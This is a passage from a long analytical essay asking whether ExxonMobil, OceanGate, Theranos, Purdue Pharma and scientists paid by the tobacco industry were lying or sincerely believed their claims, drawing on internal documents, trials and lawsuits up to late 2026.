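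Exxon and Mobil each had a private–public gap, a difference between what insiders wrote among themselves and what the company told everyone else, though the evidence about Mobil is thinner. An internal Mobil report in 1983 said that a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C. In 1995 Mobil helped to write an industry primer that called the arguments of climate contrarians unconvincing. Two years later, a Mobil advertorial claimed that "we still don't know" what role man-made greenhouse gases might play. Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, called the effect of fossil fuels on the climate an "unproven theory" in a 1996 article.

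The *Reply* points out that ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf to write the review for use in its defence against lawsuits, and that Swarup's comment did not disclose the payment. That is a good reason to read her review carefully, but it does not refute it, and the *Reply* says much more about who paid for it than about her criticisms. Supran and Oreskes are not disinterested either, since both have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in such companies. According to the *Reply*, though, Swarup did not challenge their findings about any of the 187 documents.

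### Scientists, managers and publicists

Most of the accurate work came from a small group of scientists. James Black briefed Exxon's top management committee in 1977. Brian Flannery led much of the modelling in the 1980s, and Haroon Kheshgi, who joined in 1986, co-authored 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed papers. Kheshgi also helped write the summary of the IPCC's 2001 report, which attributed most of the warming of the previous fifty years to human activities. As far as these documents show, the scientists mostly told their managers and other scientists what they believed.

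The managers got the information from Black's briefing, the 1982 document and, at a company conference in 1984, a presentation that compared Exxon's estimates with those of leading research institutions. In 1980, with advice from an outside public relations firm, Exxon drew up a communications plan to reach "opinion leaders who are not scientists". A 1988 internal memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Like the tobacco memo about doubt, the 1988 memo is weak evidence of what its author believed.

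Some people moved between the scientists and the publicists, so knowledge of warming wasn't confined to the scientists. D. G. Levine co-signed a 1982 letter reporting that Exxon's research agreed with the scientific consensus. In 1989 he wrote one of the two documents that Supran and Oreskes cite for the strategy of stressing uncertainty. Flannery called his team's modelling "state of the art" in 1985, and in 2002 he complained inside the company that the IPCC was biased towards playing down uncertainty. He may have changed his mind or been arguing his employer's case. By then some outside scientists disputed the consensus, so a manager who wanted to disbelieve it could find respectable-looking support.

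Raymond is the hardest person to judge. In a 2002 speech he said that "We in ExxonMobil do not believe" science had shown a link between fossil fuels and warming. This misrepresented what the company's best-informed people believed, since its main climate scientist had just helped write a summary that affirmed the link, but it may have been Raymond's own opinion. He said much the same in 2005, and he could point to scientists who agreed with him. The studies compare documents without tracing which ones he had read, and they have no equivalent of Wakeham's memo to Cullman at Philip Morris. But by 2005 the company's scientists had worked on the question for decades, so its head is unlikely to have been ignorant of the evidence. He was either lying or discounting evidence that he had every opportunity to check.

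Differences in belief between parts of the company explain the record better than the idea that the whole company knew the truth and lied. The company is still at fault. Somebody had to decide that the advertorials would leave out what the scientists had concluded, and the company had experts, including Kheshgi, who could have checked them. His work was not secret, so anyone who approved the advertorials without consulting it was at least reckless.

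### Why New York lost

The attorney general of New York began investigating Exxon in 2015, shortly after journalists published the memos. In the case that reached court in October 2019, the state accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it planned for the cost of future climate regulation. According to the state, the company publicly described one set of assumed carbon costs but used lower ones, or none, when it evaluated its own projects. The case was much narrower than the trial many people had expected about what the company had known.

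ExxonMobil replied that it used one figure to estimate how climate policies around the world would affect demand for oil and gas, and the other to estimate what a particular project would have to pay for its emissions. Justice Barry Ostrager, who heard the case without a jury, ruled for the company that December. He found that the state had not proved any misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor, and noted that it had produced no investor who claimed to have been misled.

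The state lost because Ostrager was not persuaded that the statements were misleading in any way that mattered to investors. It did not have to prove that anyone lied, since it had dropped its two claims of ordinary fraud at the end of the trial, and New York's securities law, the Martin Act, does not require proof of intent. The old memos did not help the state because they were about whether the planet would warm, and the case was about the company's accounting. Ostrager stressed that this was a securities case and expressly declined to absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change, so his ruling is not a finding that the advertorials were honest.

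### The lawsuits in late 2026

Other governments have sued more directly over what the companies told the public. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. They allege that the companies deceived people about the effects of fossil fuels and should therefore pay part of the cost of wildfires, floods and drought. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in May 2025, and the US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026. The justices have to decide whether federal law blocks such claims, and whether they can hear the appeal before a trial. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reports that they did not examine the alleged deception.

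The companies argue that Boulder is using Colorado law to regulate worldwide pollution. Boulder replies that it is seeking compensation for local damage caused in part by deception. The outcome may depend on which description the court accepts, according to the National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* (2026). Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan called the climate suits "Chapter 3" after those against tobacco and opioid companies, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked why earlier rulings had not already barred the climate suits. Because Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, the court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado decision standing. The court will probably take several months to rule.

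Elsewhere the companies have mostly been winning. Maryland's highest court dismissed three climate suits in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* (2026), and a federal appeals court had earlier rejected New York City's. State courts have also dismissed suits by Charleston and New Jersey, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future*, though New Jersey's appeal is on hold until the Supreme Court rules. Honolulu's suit has survived so far and is in the trial court. The dismissals concerned whether state law can apply to global emissions, so they did not settle whether anyone lied.

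A broad ruling for the companies could end more than two dozen similar cases without a court deciding that question. If Boulder's case goes ahead, each side will have to hand over relevant internal documents during discovery. Boulder's lawyers could use them to find out who approved the advertorials and which of the scientists' reports those people had read.

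## Did the founders of Theranos and OceanGate believe their own claims?

It is hard to establish who had read which report in a large oil company, but easier to establish who knew of warnings at OceanGate, a small firm in Washington State that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, received the warnings himself, overruled them and often spoke for the company. He also piloted its submersible, Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan's hull collapsed more than 3,300 metres down, killing Rush and the four other people on board.

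Stockton Rush had made similar dives before and almost certainly did not expect to die on Titan's last one, which is strong evidence that he believed in his own product. Yet the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes years of misleading statements to customers and officials, and lists his efforts to present Titan as indestructible among the factors that contributed to the disaster.

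### What Rush was told

Titan's passengers sat inside a carbon fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first version of the submersible and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He wanted nobody to use it until the company had dealt with them. He noted in his report (OceanGate, 2018) that the engineering director had refused to give him the viewport's pressure test records.

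Rush and other managers met Lochridge the next day, and Rush recorded the two-hour conversation. Rush said the company had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that this approach was now "fundamentally opposite" to the one Rush wanted. He also said he would not force people to join his "religion". Four days later OceanGate fired Lochridge, who testified that he lost his job for being "anti-project", according to Good Morning America. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which had a backlog and never started an investigation. OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew the complaint that December.

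More than 20 submersible specialists also signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices, and he phoned its organiser to object. In April 2019 he took three people down to 3,760 metres in the Bahamas. One of them, an experienced submersible owner, heard noises like gunshots and emailed Rush that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down. When the owner asked what would make him cancel further dives, Rush answered that he planned up to five more to collect acoustic data. OceanGate's engineering director then refused to approve that summer's trips to the *Titanic*. At the end of May, a pilot with a flashlight found a crack about four feet long in the hull.

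According to a former OceanGate director, Rush wanted to grind out the crack, repair the hull and dive again within three weeks. The company retired the hull only after pressure-chamber tests confirmed that it had weakened. So Rush could change his mind about a particular hull, but only when the evidence was overwhelming.

Much of this comes from former employees, some of whom Rush had fired, and he is not alive to answer them. However, the recording, the emails and photographs of the damaged hull support the main points.

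### What OceanGate told customers and officials

The U.S. Coast Guard identified several statements that conflicted with what the company knew:

| Audience | What OceanGate stated or implied | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, June 2019 | The expedition was off because the operator of the support ship had withdrawn | The hull was cracked and could not reach the wreck, which the letter left out |
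| Customers, from 2021 | Titan had a long record of dives | The total included 49 dives by the scrapped first hull |
| The Coast Guard's licensing centre, 2020 | Titan measured 26 gross tons | An informal estimate put it at about 4 |
| A federal court, 2021 | Titan was registered in the Bahamas | No country had registered it |

At best, OceanGate's letter of June 2019 used a true statement, that the ship's operator had pulled out, to hide a more important fact from customers who were deciding whether to wait another year or ask for their money back. A former intern told investigators that the company instructed employees to keep the crack secret.

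The dive count falsely reassured customers about the second hull. OceanGate tested that hull on 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking customers to the wreck at about 3,800 metres. The company counted the last dive as number 88, but it was only about the 39th for that hull. Even an honest count would have been weak evidence of safety, because deep dives can gradually damage a carbon fibre hull, and OceanGate had no analysis of how many this one could survive.

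The false statements to officials are poor evidence that Rush thought Titan was dangerous. The false tonnage helped him obtain a captain's licence. He had told an employee who was a Coast Guard reservist that he would register Titan in the Bahamas and work in international waters to avoid American rules. He claimed that the societies that certify vessels held back innovation, and he told CBS in 2021 that he had "broken some rules" to build Titan. A man who considers a rule pointless may lie to get around it while sincerely believing that his passengers are safe. Hiding the crack can't be explained that way, because the crack concerned the strength of the hull, and the only reason to hide it was that customers would have cared.

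OceanGate disclosed some of the danger. In its liability waivers, it called Titan experimental and listed death as a possible outcome. It emailed customers a draft, but went through it with them and had them sign only after they had paid and travelled to the departure point. No one would have learned from such a general warning that the previous hull had cracked.

### What Rush avoided finding out

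Rush based much of his confidence on Titan's monitoring system, which used sensors to pick up sounds from the hull and measure how it deformed under pressure. He repeatedly said it would warn the crew if the hull was in danger of failing. An engineer from the University of Washington told investigators that the system was designed to show between dives whether the hull needed to be inspected or retired, not to predict a collapse during a dive.

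Rush did little to make the system work even as he described it. The Jerusalem Post reported from the investigation that he set all of its alert thresholds himself and was completely opposed to an audible alarm. In July 2022, people inside Titan heard a loud bang as it came up from its 80th dive. Data recorded that season indicated significant structural damage. The U.S. Coast Guard could not establish whether OceanGate had failed to review the data, misunderstood it or deliberately ignored it. The NTSB (2025), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also faulted the company's analysis of the data.

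Rush then left the post of engineering director empty for the 2023 season. The Coast Guard's investigators point out that this removed a person who might have stopped the dives, as the engineering director had done in 2019. But Rush may have left the post empty to save a salary, because the company was short of money. He had advanced it $1.85 million in the year before the disaster, and it had asked employees to go without pay for a time.

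Rush probably believed in Titan, but he protected that belief by getting rid of people who challenged it and neglecting data that might have undermined it. This combines sincere motivated belief with strategic ignorance. He also deceived people about specific facts, such as the crack, that would have made them doubt his belief.

### What Theranos claimed and what its devices could do

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos as a college student. The company claimed it could test accurately for conditions such as cancer and diabetes with a few drops of blood, according to Duffy and Gold (2026) in *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison*. Theranos raised $945 million and was once valued at $9 billion.

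The Edison, the device Theranos used for patients, ran only about a dozen kinds of test. The company's laboratory did most of its other tests on conventional machines from other manufacturers, including Siemens analysers that it had altered to take small samples. Theranos did not tell investors or patients about this. Kingshuk Das, a former director of the laboratory, testified at Holmes's trial that the company's device was "unsuitable for clinical use", Courthouse News reported.

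Holmes testified that she had kept the altered machines secret because the alterations were valuable and bigger companies could have copied them. Protecting a trade secret is a legitimate reason not to explain how a machine works, but it does not justify letting investors think that Theranos's own device was running the tests.

The drug company logos are even harder to reconcile with good faith. Holmes added the logos of Pfizer and Schering-Plough to reports that Theranos had written praising its own technology, then sent the reports out. Readers took them to be the drug companies' own conclusions. At trial, Holmes admitted adding the logos. She said she had wanted to show that the work was done in partnership with the companies, and that she wished she had handled it differently. Theranos had worked with both companies, so her explanation is not absurd, but the logos were a very misleading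 way to convey a partnership, and she can't have believed that the companies had added them.

Holmes argued that she had tried to build something difficult and failed. Over several days of testimony, she said she had relied on what her scientists told her and had believed that a newer device would be able to run any blood test. Good faith is a defence to fraud, so her lawyers also stressed that she had never sold her shares, which were worth billions of dollars on paper.

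The unsold shares support the claim that Holmes expected Theranos to succeed, but they are much weaker evidence that she was honest with investors. A founder who knew her device could run only a dozen tests, but expected it to run hundreds within a few years, would have had the same reason to keep her shares. She would also have had a reason to exaggerate, since the company needed money to last until then.

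### The verdicts

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and her former partner, with the same twelve counts. They had separate trials with different juries. Holmes's trial ran from 2021 into 2022, and Balwani's took place in 2022.

| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors (1 count) | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wire fraud against investors (6 counts) | Guilty on three; the jury could not agree on the other three | Guilty on all six |
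| Conspiracy to defraud patients (1 count) | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Wire fraud against patients (4 counts) | Not guilty on three; prosecutors dropped the fourth during the trial | Guilty on all four |

To convict Holmes on the four investor counts, the jury had to be sure that she intended to defraud. It therefore rejected, on those counts, the claim that she had honestly told investors what she believed. It did not have to decide whether she expected the technology to work one day.

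Holmes's acquittals on the patient counts mean only that the prosecution did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had set out to defraud patients. They do not show that she sincerely thought the patients' tests were accurate. Her intentions towards patients were harder to prove because she dealt with large investors personally, whereas patients mostly dealt with clinics and advertisements. Balwani's jury convicted him on the patient counts, but he had overseen the laboratory, and the evidence in the two trials was not identical. The three counts on which Holmes's jury could not agree are not evidence either way about what she believed.

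In February 2025 the federal appeals court upheld the convictions of Holmes and Balwani. CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes* reports that Judge Jacqueline Nguyen called the promise of hundreds of tests from a drop of blood a "mirage", and gives the prison terms as 135 months for Holmes and 155 for Balwani. The court agreed with Holmes that the trial judge was wrong to admit part of Das's testimony, but considered the error too minor to matter. It also upheld an order that the two repay $452 million. The court staff's summary of the ruling, *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), describes the fraud as being about the technology's "achievements", meaning what it had already done.

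Nguyen issued an amended opinion in December 2025, and Balwani took his case to the Supreme Court. He argued that prosecutors had failed to correct false testimony by investors, according to *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices* (Berg, 2026). *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* (Field, 2026) reported on 6 October 2026 that the court had declined to hear the case.

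Holmes has asked President Trump to shorten her sentence, and posts on her X account have proclaimed her innocence (Voreacos, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to shorten prison sentence for Theranos fraud*). She is reportedly due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*). Her claims of innocence don't settle what she believed at the time, because a guilty person who wanted to go home, or who had since persuaded herself she was innocent, would also make them.

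### Belief about the future, statements about the present

A founder who tells investors "our device will run two hundred tests" is making a forecast, and she is sincere if she believes it, even if her optimism is unreasonable. If she says "our device runs two hundred tests" and knows that it runs twelve, she is lying about the present. Her confidence that the number will rise makes no difference, because the investor is paying in the false belief that the company already has the technology.

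People who strongly believe in a project may easily ignore this distinction. If Holmes was sure that the device would soon work, she may have felt that she was only describing it a little early, and that an honest answer would have ruined a company that deserved to survive. Rush may have felt much the same about the crack, since he planned to repair or replace the hull anyway. In both cases the belief would have been a motive for the deception, and it could also have made the deception feel harmless, because someone who expects success does not expect anybody to get hurt.

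Founders are often this confident. In 1988 the management researchers Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 new business owners in the United States. Eighty-one percent put their chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third put it at ten in ten. They gave similar businesses noticeably lower odds. Not all of them can have been right, since many new firms close within a few years.

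The survey makes it more plausible that Holmes and Rush sincerely expected to succeed. However, it covered ordinary small businesses, and few of their owners were asking anyone to trust them with a medical diagnosis or a dive to the *Titanic*. Its results also partly reflect who starts companies, because people who rate their chances as poor mostly don't. Badly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones, so an investor or a passenger can learn very little from a founder's confidence.

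## Was Purdue Pharma's case for OxyContin deception, belief or both?

Purdue Pharma, a drug company owned by the Sackler family, began selling OxyContin in 1996 as a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone, taken every twelve hours. Purdue's sales representatives told doctors that it was less addictive than other opioid painkillers, and an affiliated company later admitted in court that some staff had meant to mislead doctors. But many doctors with no stake in OxyContin already believed that pain patients rarely became addicted to opioids, so someone at Purdue could have honestly made the same mistake.

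### Where the belief came from

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. Becker recounts in the *BMJ* that it reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioids. Jick told *The New York Times* in 2003 that the study had not followed patients after they left hospital. The letter therefore contained no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months or years.

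In 2017 Leung and colleagues published an analysis of 608 citations of the letter. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that 72% of these presented the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. People can make this mistake without any financial motive. For example, an Inverse article about the misuse of the letter also described the letter as a finding about patients with chronic pain.

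Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale. Purdue's marketing may have helped spread it, but a new opioid would have prompted more papers about opioids anyway.

The other well-known source was a 1986 report by Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley, pain specialists in New York. They described 38 patients who had taken opioids for chronic pain not caused by cancer, and reported trouble managing the drugs in only two, both with a history of drug abuse. These were at least the right kind of patient, but there were far too few to show that addiction was rare. Even if one such patient in twenty became addicted, a group of 38 would contain no cases about one time in seven.

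Portenoy published the report ten years before OxyContin went on sale, so Purdue's campaign for the drug cannot have given him the idea. He later accepted money from Purdue and other opioid makers and became a prominent advocate of wider prescribing. In a 2012 interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, he conceded that, by that year's standards, he had taught doctors misinformation. Jick regrets how people used his letter, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, but the letter made no claim about long-term treatment for him to take back.

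### A belief on the label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved OxyContin on 12 December 1995. The approved label stated that delayed absorption, which the tablets provided, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The theory was that a drug produces less of a high when it enters the blood slowly. That is plausible for someone who swallows the tablet whole, but a crushed tablet no longer releases the drug slowly.

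The sentence only reports an opinion, as "We consider the risk low" does, but it doesn't identify who holds it. Purdue had no clinical study showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse than other painkillers. Its affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, conceded this in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* that accompanied its 2007 guilty plea in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia. Two months before the FDA approved OxyContin, one of the agency's medical reviewers wrote of the comparison with ordinary oxycodone, "I would not allow a 'better' claim."

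Purdue had a commercial reason to want such a claim. Early in 1995 its market researchers held focus groups with forty doctors, some of whom worried that OxyContin would be addictive. The researchers recorded the drug's potential for abuse as its "biggest negative".

Someone who believed the theory could have written the label's cautious wording in good faith. But some sales representatives turned that wording into the claim that OxyContin caused no "buzz" and could even be used to "weed out" addicts. Purdue also trained its representatives to say that abusers would find it harder to extract the oxycodone for injection. In the company's own study, crushing a 10 mg tablet, stirring it into water and drawing the liquid through cotton recovered about 68% of the drug.

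### What Purdue's staff knew, and what doctors heard

Most of the dates below come from the *Agreed Statement*. The Canadian advertisement comes from an advocacy document, Dalhousie University's *Facts supporting call for a criminal investigation of Purdue Pharma in Canada*.

| Date | What some staff knew | What doctors heard |
|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | No clinical study shows that OxyContin is less addictive or less open to abuse | The label: slow absorption "is believed" to reduce abuse |
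| May 1997 | Many doctors wrongly think oxycodone is weaker than morphine | Nothing, because staff do not want to correct them |
| February 1999 | Eight patients in an arthritis trial may have had withdrawal symptoms | March 2000: a journal article reports no withdrawal syndrome during planned breaks from the drug |
| By March 2000 | People in several communities are abusing or diverting OxyContin | September 2000: a Canadian advertisement calls drug abuse "not a problem" in suitable pain patients |
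| February 2001 | A new review lists eleven trial patients with possible withdrawal symptoms | Some sales representatives receive 10,615 more copies of the article by the end of June |

The 1997 discussion is strong evidence of deception because the staff acknowledged that doctors were wrong to think oxycodone was weaker than morphine, yet decided not to do anything "to make physicians think that oxycodone was stronger or equal to morphine". By leaving the mistake uncorrected, the staff could mislead doctors without saying anything false, and a doctor who thought he was prescribing a weak opioid would have been less careful with it.

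Purdue's use of graphs is harder to excuse. In October 1995 it sent the FDA draft advertising that claimed OxyContin produced fewer peaks and valleys in the blood than ordinary oxycodone. The agency suggested putting both drugs' blood levels on the graph so that readers could judge the claim. Purdue replied in January 1996 that it had deleted the claim. In December 1998 a pharmacist working for Purdue taught a version of the claim to all the company's district sales managers, with a graph that did not show the actual trial data. From 1999, some new representatives drew their own graphs during training. Anyone who knew about the exchange with the FDA could hardly have thought the graphs were honest, but a new recruit might well have believed what his trainers told him.

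The withdrawal data were more ambiguous at first. In the arthritis trial, patients took planned breaks from OxyContin, and 28 of them, or 26%, had symptoms during at least one break. In a February 1999 analysis, a British affiliate of Purdue noted that symptoms such as nervousness and insomnia can come from returning pain as well as from withdrawal, so calling them withdrawal might be a mistake. The affiliate also advised that over-reporting was safer than under-reporting. An honest scientist could have read the analysis and remained unsure whether the symptoms were withdrawal.

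The article that Purdue staff helped write conveyed very little of that uncertainty. It reported that two patients had withdrawal symptoms after abruptly stopping higher doses, but concluded that patients on less than 60 mg a day could stop without tapering. In May 2000, two months after publication, Purdue's medical department told colleagues that it had received at least three calls in two days about patients who could not stop without withdrawal symptoms. In June the company promoted the article to its whole sales force. After the review of February 2001, an employee asked a supervisor whether the withdrawal data were worth writing up, or whether this would "add to the current negative press". The supervisor advised against it. By then the employee was considering publicity as well as science, but the supervisor's reply is too short for us to tell which decided the matter.

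Doctors still disagree about the article. In July 2026, Kolodny (2026), an addiction specialist who has testified for plaintiffs against opioid makers, and seven co-signatories asked the journal to retract it. According to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request*, the journal refused because it saw no fabrication or falsification. Roy Fleischmann, a co-author, said he had told a grand jury that he did not have all the relevant information when the team wrote the article. He signed Kolodny's letter, then withdrew his support and called the article "100% accurate".

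Both sides may have a point. The article states that nobody reported withdrawal syndrome as an adverse event during the breaks, which seems literally true because no investigator used that label. But the Purdue staff who had seen the British analysis knew why that statement might mislead readers. An outside author who had not seen the analysis could honestly have signed the same statement.

The abuse reports allow a more innocent reading. An executive could have told himself that addicts, not pain patients, were misusing the tablets, and the Canadian advertisement was only about suitable patients. The *Agreed Statement* also does not show that whoever approved that advertisement had seen the American reports. In November 2000, Purdue staff amended the label to say that slow absorption was believed to reduce abuse "when used properly for the management of pain". That wording fits the executive's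 theory but also suggests that the staff knew the original was too broad. Yet representatives kept telling doctors that OxyContin had less potential for abuse and addiction, which the new wording did not support either.

### What the company admitted in 2007

Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty in 2007 to the felony of misbranding a drug with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that "certain PURDUE supervisors and employees", whom it did not name, had that intent when they marketed OxyContin as less addictive, less open to abuse, and less likely to cause tolerance and withdrawal than other pain medicines. The admission covers 12 December 1995 to 30 June 2001. The start date is the day the FDA approved the drug, so we can't infer from it when anyone stopped believing the claims.

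Three executives pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of misdemeanour misbranding: Michael Friedman, the former chief executive; Howard Udell, the chief legal officer; and Paul Goldenheim, the former chief scientific officer. The offence is a form of strict liability. An executive is liable if he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the misbranding, even if he neither knew about it nor intended it. The three did not agree that they had personal knowledge of all the facts, but they let the court accept those facts as part of the basis for their pleas.

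The executives paid $34.5 million between them and avoided prison. In his *Opinion and Order*, Judge Jones called prison a close question but ruled it out because the government had offered no proof that they knew of the wrongdoing. The company agreed to pay about $600 million, having taken in about $2.8 billion from OxyContin during the period.

According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), the prosecutor, John Brownlee, said in a television interview that investigators had been unable to link the misbranding to individuals' decisions and had instead found a corporate culture that allowed it. This explanation is not very satisfying, because the *Agreed Statement* describes two individuals, an employee and a supervisor, deciding to leave data unpublished. However, their exchange might not have been enough to convict either of them of fraud.

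Purdue said it accepted responsibility for "past misstatements" and that these had ended before July 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma, Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding OxyContin, Fined $634.5M*.

### The second plea and the Sacklers

Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty in November 2020 to three felonies: a conspiracy to defraud the United States and violate the drug laws, and two conspiracies to pay illegal kickbacks. It admitted that the first conspiracy began in May 2007, the month Purdue Frederick and the three executives signed the *Agreed Statement*.

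According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, Purdue told the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to stop opioids from reaching the black market. Meanwhile, it continued to market its opioids to more than 100 providers it had "good reason to believe" were diverting them. It also paid two doctors to write more prescriptions and an electronic health records company to encourage orders for its drugs.

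These admissions were about diversion and bribery, and Purdue did not plead guilty to lying about how often patients become addicted. People can also have good reason to believe something without knowing it, so some of the staff involved may have avoided finding out. That excuse is weak for anyone who knew which doctors the representatives were visiting and also assured the DEA that the programme worked.

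Five members of the Sackler family agreed to pay $225 million in a separate civil settlement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations*, the government alleged that they knew in 2012 that the legitimate market for Purdue's opioids had shrunk, but still asked executives to win back sales and approved a campaign aimed at doctors who already prescribed extreme amounts. The settlement made no finding that the allegations were true.

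The Sackler family maintains that its members on Purdue's board acted ethically and lawfully. Asked at a 2021 bankruptcy hearing whether he bore any responsibility for the opioid crisis, Richard Sackler, a former Purdue president, said no. Kathe Sackler told a congressional committee in December 2020 that, given what she knew and believed at the time, she could find nothing she should have done differently. No criminal trial has tested her claim about what she believed.

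A federal judge sentenced Purdue in April 2026 and called its conduct a "purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". Prosecutors had charged only the company, according to AP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026). They had agreed to collect just $225 million of the $8.3 billion in federal penalties and claims, to leave money for a wider settlement of thousands of lawsuits.

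That settlement, worth $7.4 billion, took effect on 1 May 2026. Purdue shut down, and a new company, Knoa Pharma, took over its business under directors with no connection to the Sacklers. The family made a first payment of $1.5 billion and owes another $1.4 billion by May 2029, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*. The family is to pay up to $7 billion in total over fifteen years. Claimants who accept the deal give up their right to sue the family over opioids, but the 2020 agreements did not protect anyone from criminal charges.

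Arguments over the settlement money continue. *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 a bankruptcy judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's mansion in Greenwich, Connecticut, and that the proceeds will go towards the settlement.

### Where the error ended

Purdue shared and profited from doctors' mistaken belief that opioids rarely addict pain patients. But the claim that OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids was largely Purdue's own, and the company knew from the start that it had no clinical study to support it. Doctors' honest mistake about opioids in general therefore does little to excuse Purdue's claim about OxyContin.

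In 1995 and 1996, someone at Purdue could still have sincerely expected slow absorption to reduce abuse. But presenting this to doctors as established fact was already deceptive if that person knew the studies were missing. The 1997 discussion about morphine is the earliest dated evidence in the *Agreed Statement* that staff deliberately left doctors with a false belief. By the spring of 2001, after the false graphs, the reports of abuse and two reviews of the withdrawal data, it is very hard to believe that anyone who had seen all of it and still approved the marketing was acting in good faith.

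Perhaps only a few people had seen all the evidence. Portenoy probably believed what he taught in the 1980s, and many sales representatives may have believed their training. The strongest evidence of deception is against supervisors whom the *Agreed Statement* does not name. Goldenheim, who ran medical and scientific affairs, was more likely than Friedman or Udell to hear about the withdrawal data, but his position alone doesn't prove that he did.

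The case that the Sacklers were sincere is weaker for the later years. By 2013 they could not reasonably rely on the old medical consensus, because Purdue Frederick had admitted in 2007 that its staff had misled doctors about addiction. They could still have believed that the doctors writing enormous numbers of prescriptions were treating real pain. Purdue and the family must now release more than 30 million documents, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*. These may show what the board had read about those doctors before it approved the campaign.

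## Were the scientists who defended tobacco and oil hired or convinced?

It helps to check whether the scientists who publicly doubted that smoking causes cancer or that fossil fuels warm the planet held those views before anyone paid them, as Russell Portenoy held his views on opioids before Purdue paid him. If a scientist already held his opinion, the payment did not create it, although it may have discouraged him from changing his mind. If the money came first, he may have sold his opinion, or he may have been considering the question for the first time.

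### Little, Fisher and Eysenck

In June 1954 the American cigarette companies' new research committee made Clarence Cook Little its scientific director. He was a distinguished geneticist who had bred the first inbred strains of laboratory mice and spent sixteen years as managing director of the American Cancer Society. *Clarence Cook Little* (Snell, 1975), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, lists papers by him on the inheritance of cancer from as early as 1915, so his interest in heredity predated his tobacco job by almost forty years. He could also be stubborn when no company was paying him. When his own laboratory found that something in mothers' milk gave mice breast tumours, the word "virus" was taboo there, and scientists elsewhere had to prove that the cause was a virus.

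Little's opinion of smoking seems to have shifted, though. In a 1944 book about cancer for general readers, he saw no definite evidence that tobacco caused lung cancer but thought it unwise to keep filling the lungs with smoke. By 1954 he sounded less cautious. *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book about climate denial, quotes him from a pamphlet of that year, *Smoke Without Fear*, saying that if smoke were a "sure-fire cause of cancer, we'd all have had it long ago". That is true but proves nothing, since a cause of cancer need not harm everyone. Little had good reason to know this, having spent his career studying why some mice get tumours and others do not. The pamphlet describes him only as the director of his laboratory, so he may have said it before the industry hired him.

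According to AAP's *Smoking-Cancer Link Inquiry*, Little told reporters when he took the job that he had no boss and would look for the correct answers even if they harmed the industry. He may have meant it. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, Little (1960) told a cancer association that he and his advisers had placed about $3.5 million in grants with independent scientists in six years. But the companies also used the committee for public relations. A document that *The Parrot and the Igloo* quotes called it "to some extent, a counter offensive" against bad publicity. Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in a 1963 memo that it worked as a public relations operation, however clean its grants might be.

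Clarence Cook Little probably believed in 1954 that nobody had proved the case against cigarettes. He is much less likely to have believed it after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, yet he kept the post until he died in 1971. SourceWatch's *Clarence Cook Little* suggests that he was constantly short of money, but it is an entry on a campaigning website and a weak source.

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who invented much of modern experimental design, had better arguments. In letters to journals in 1957 and 1958, he pointed out that smokers had chosen to smoke and had not been assigned to it at random, so a gene might incline some people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He cited evidence that identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins.

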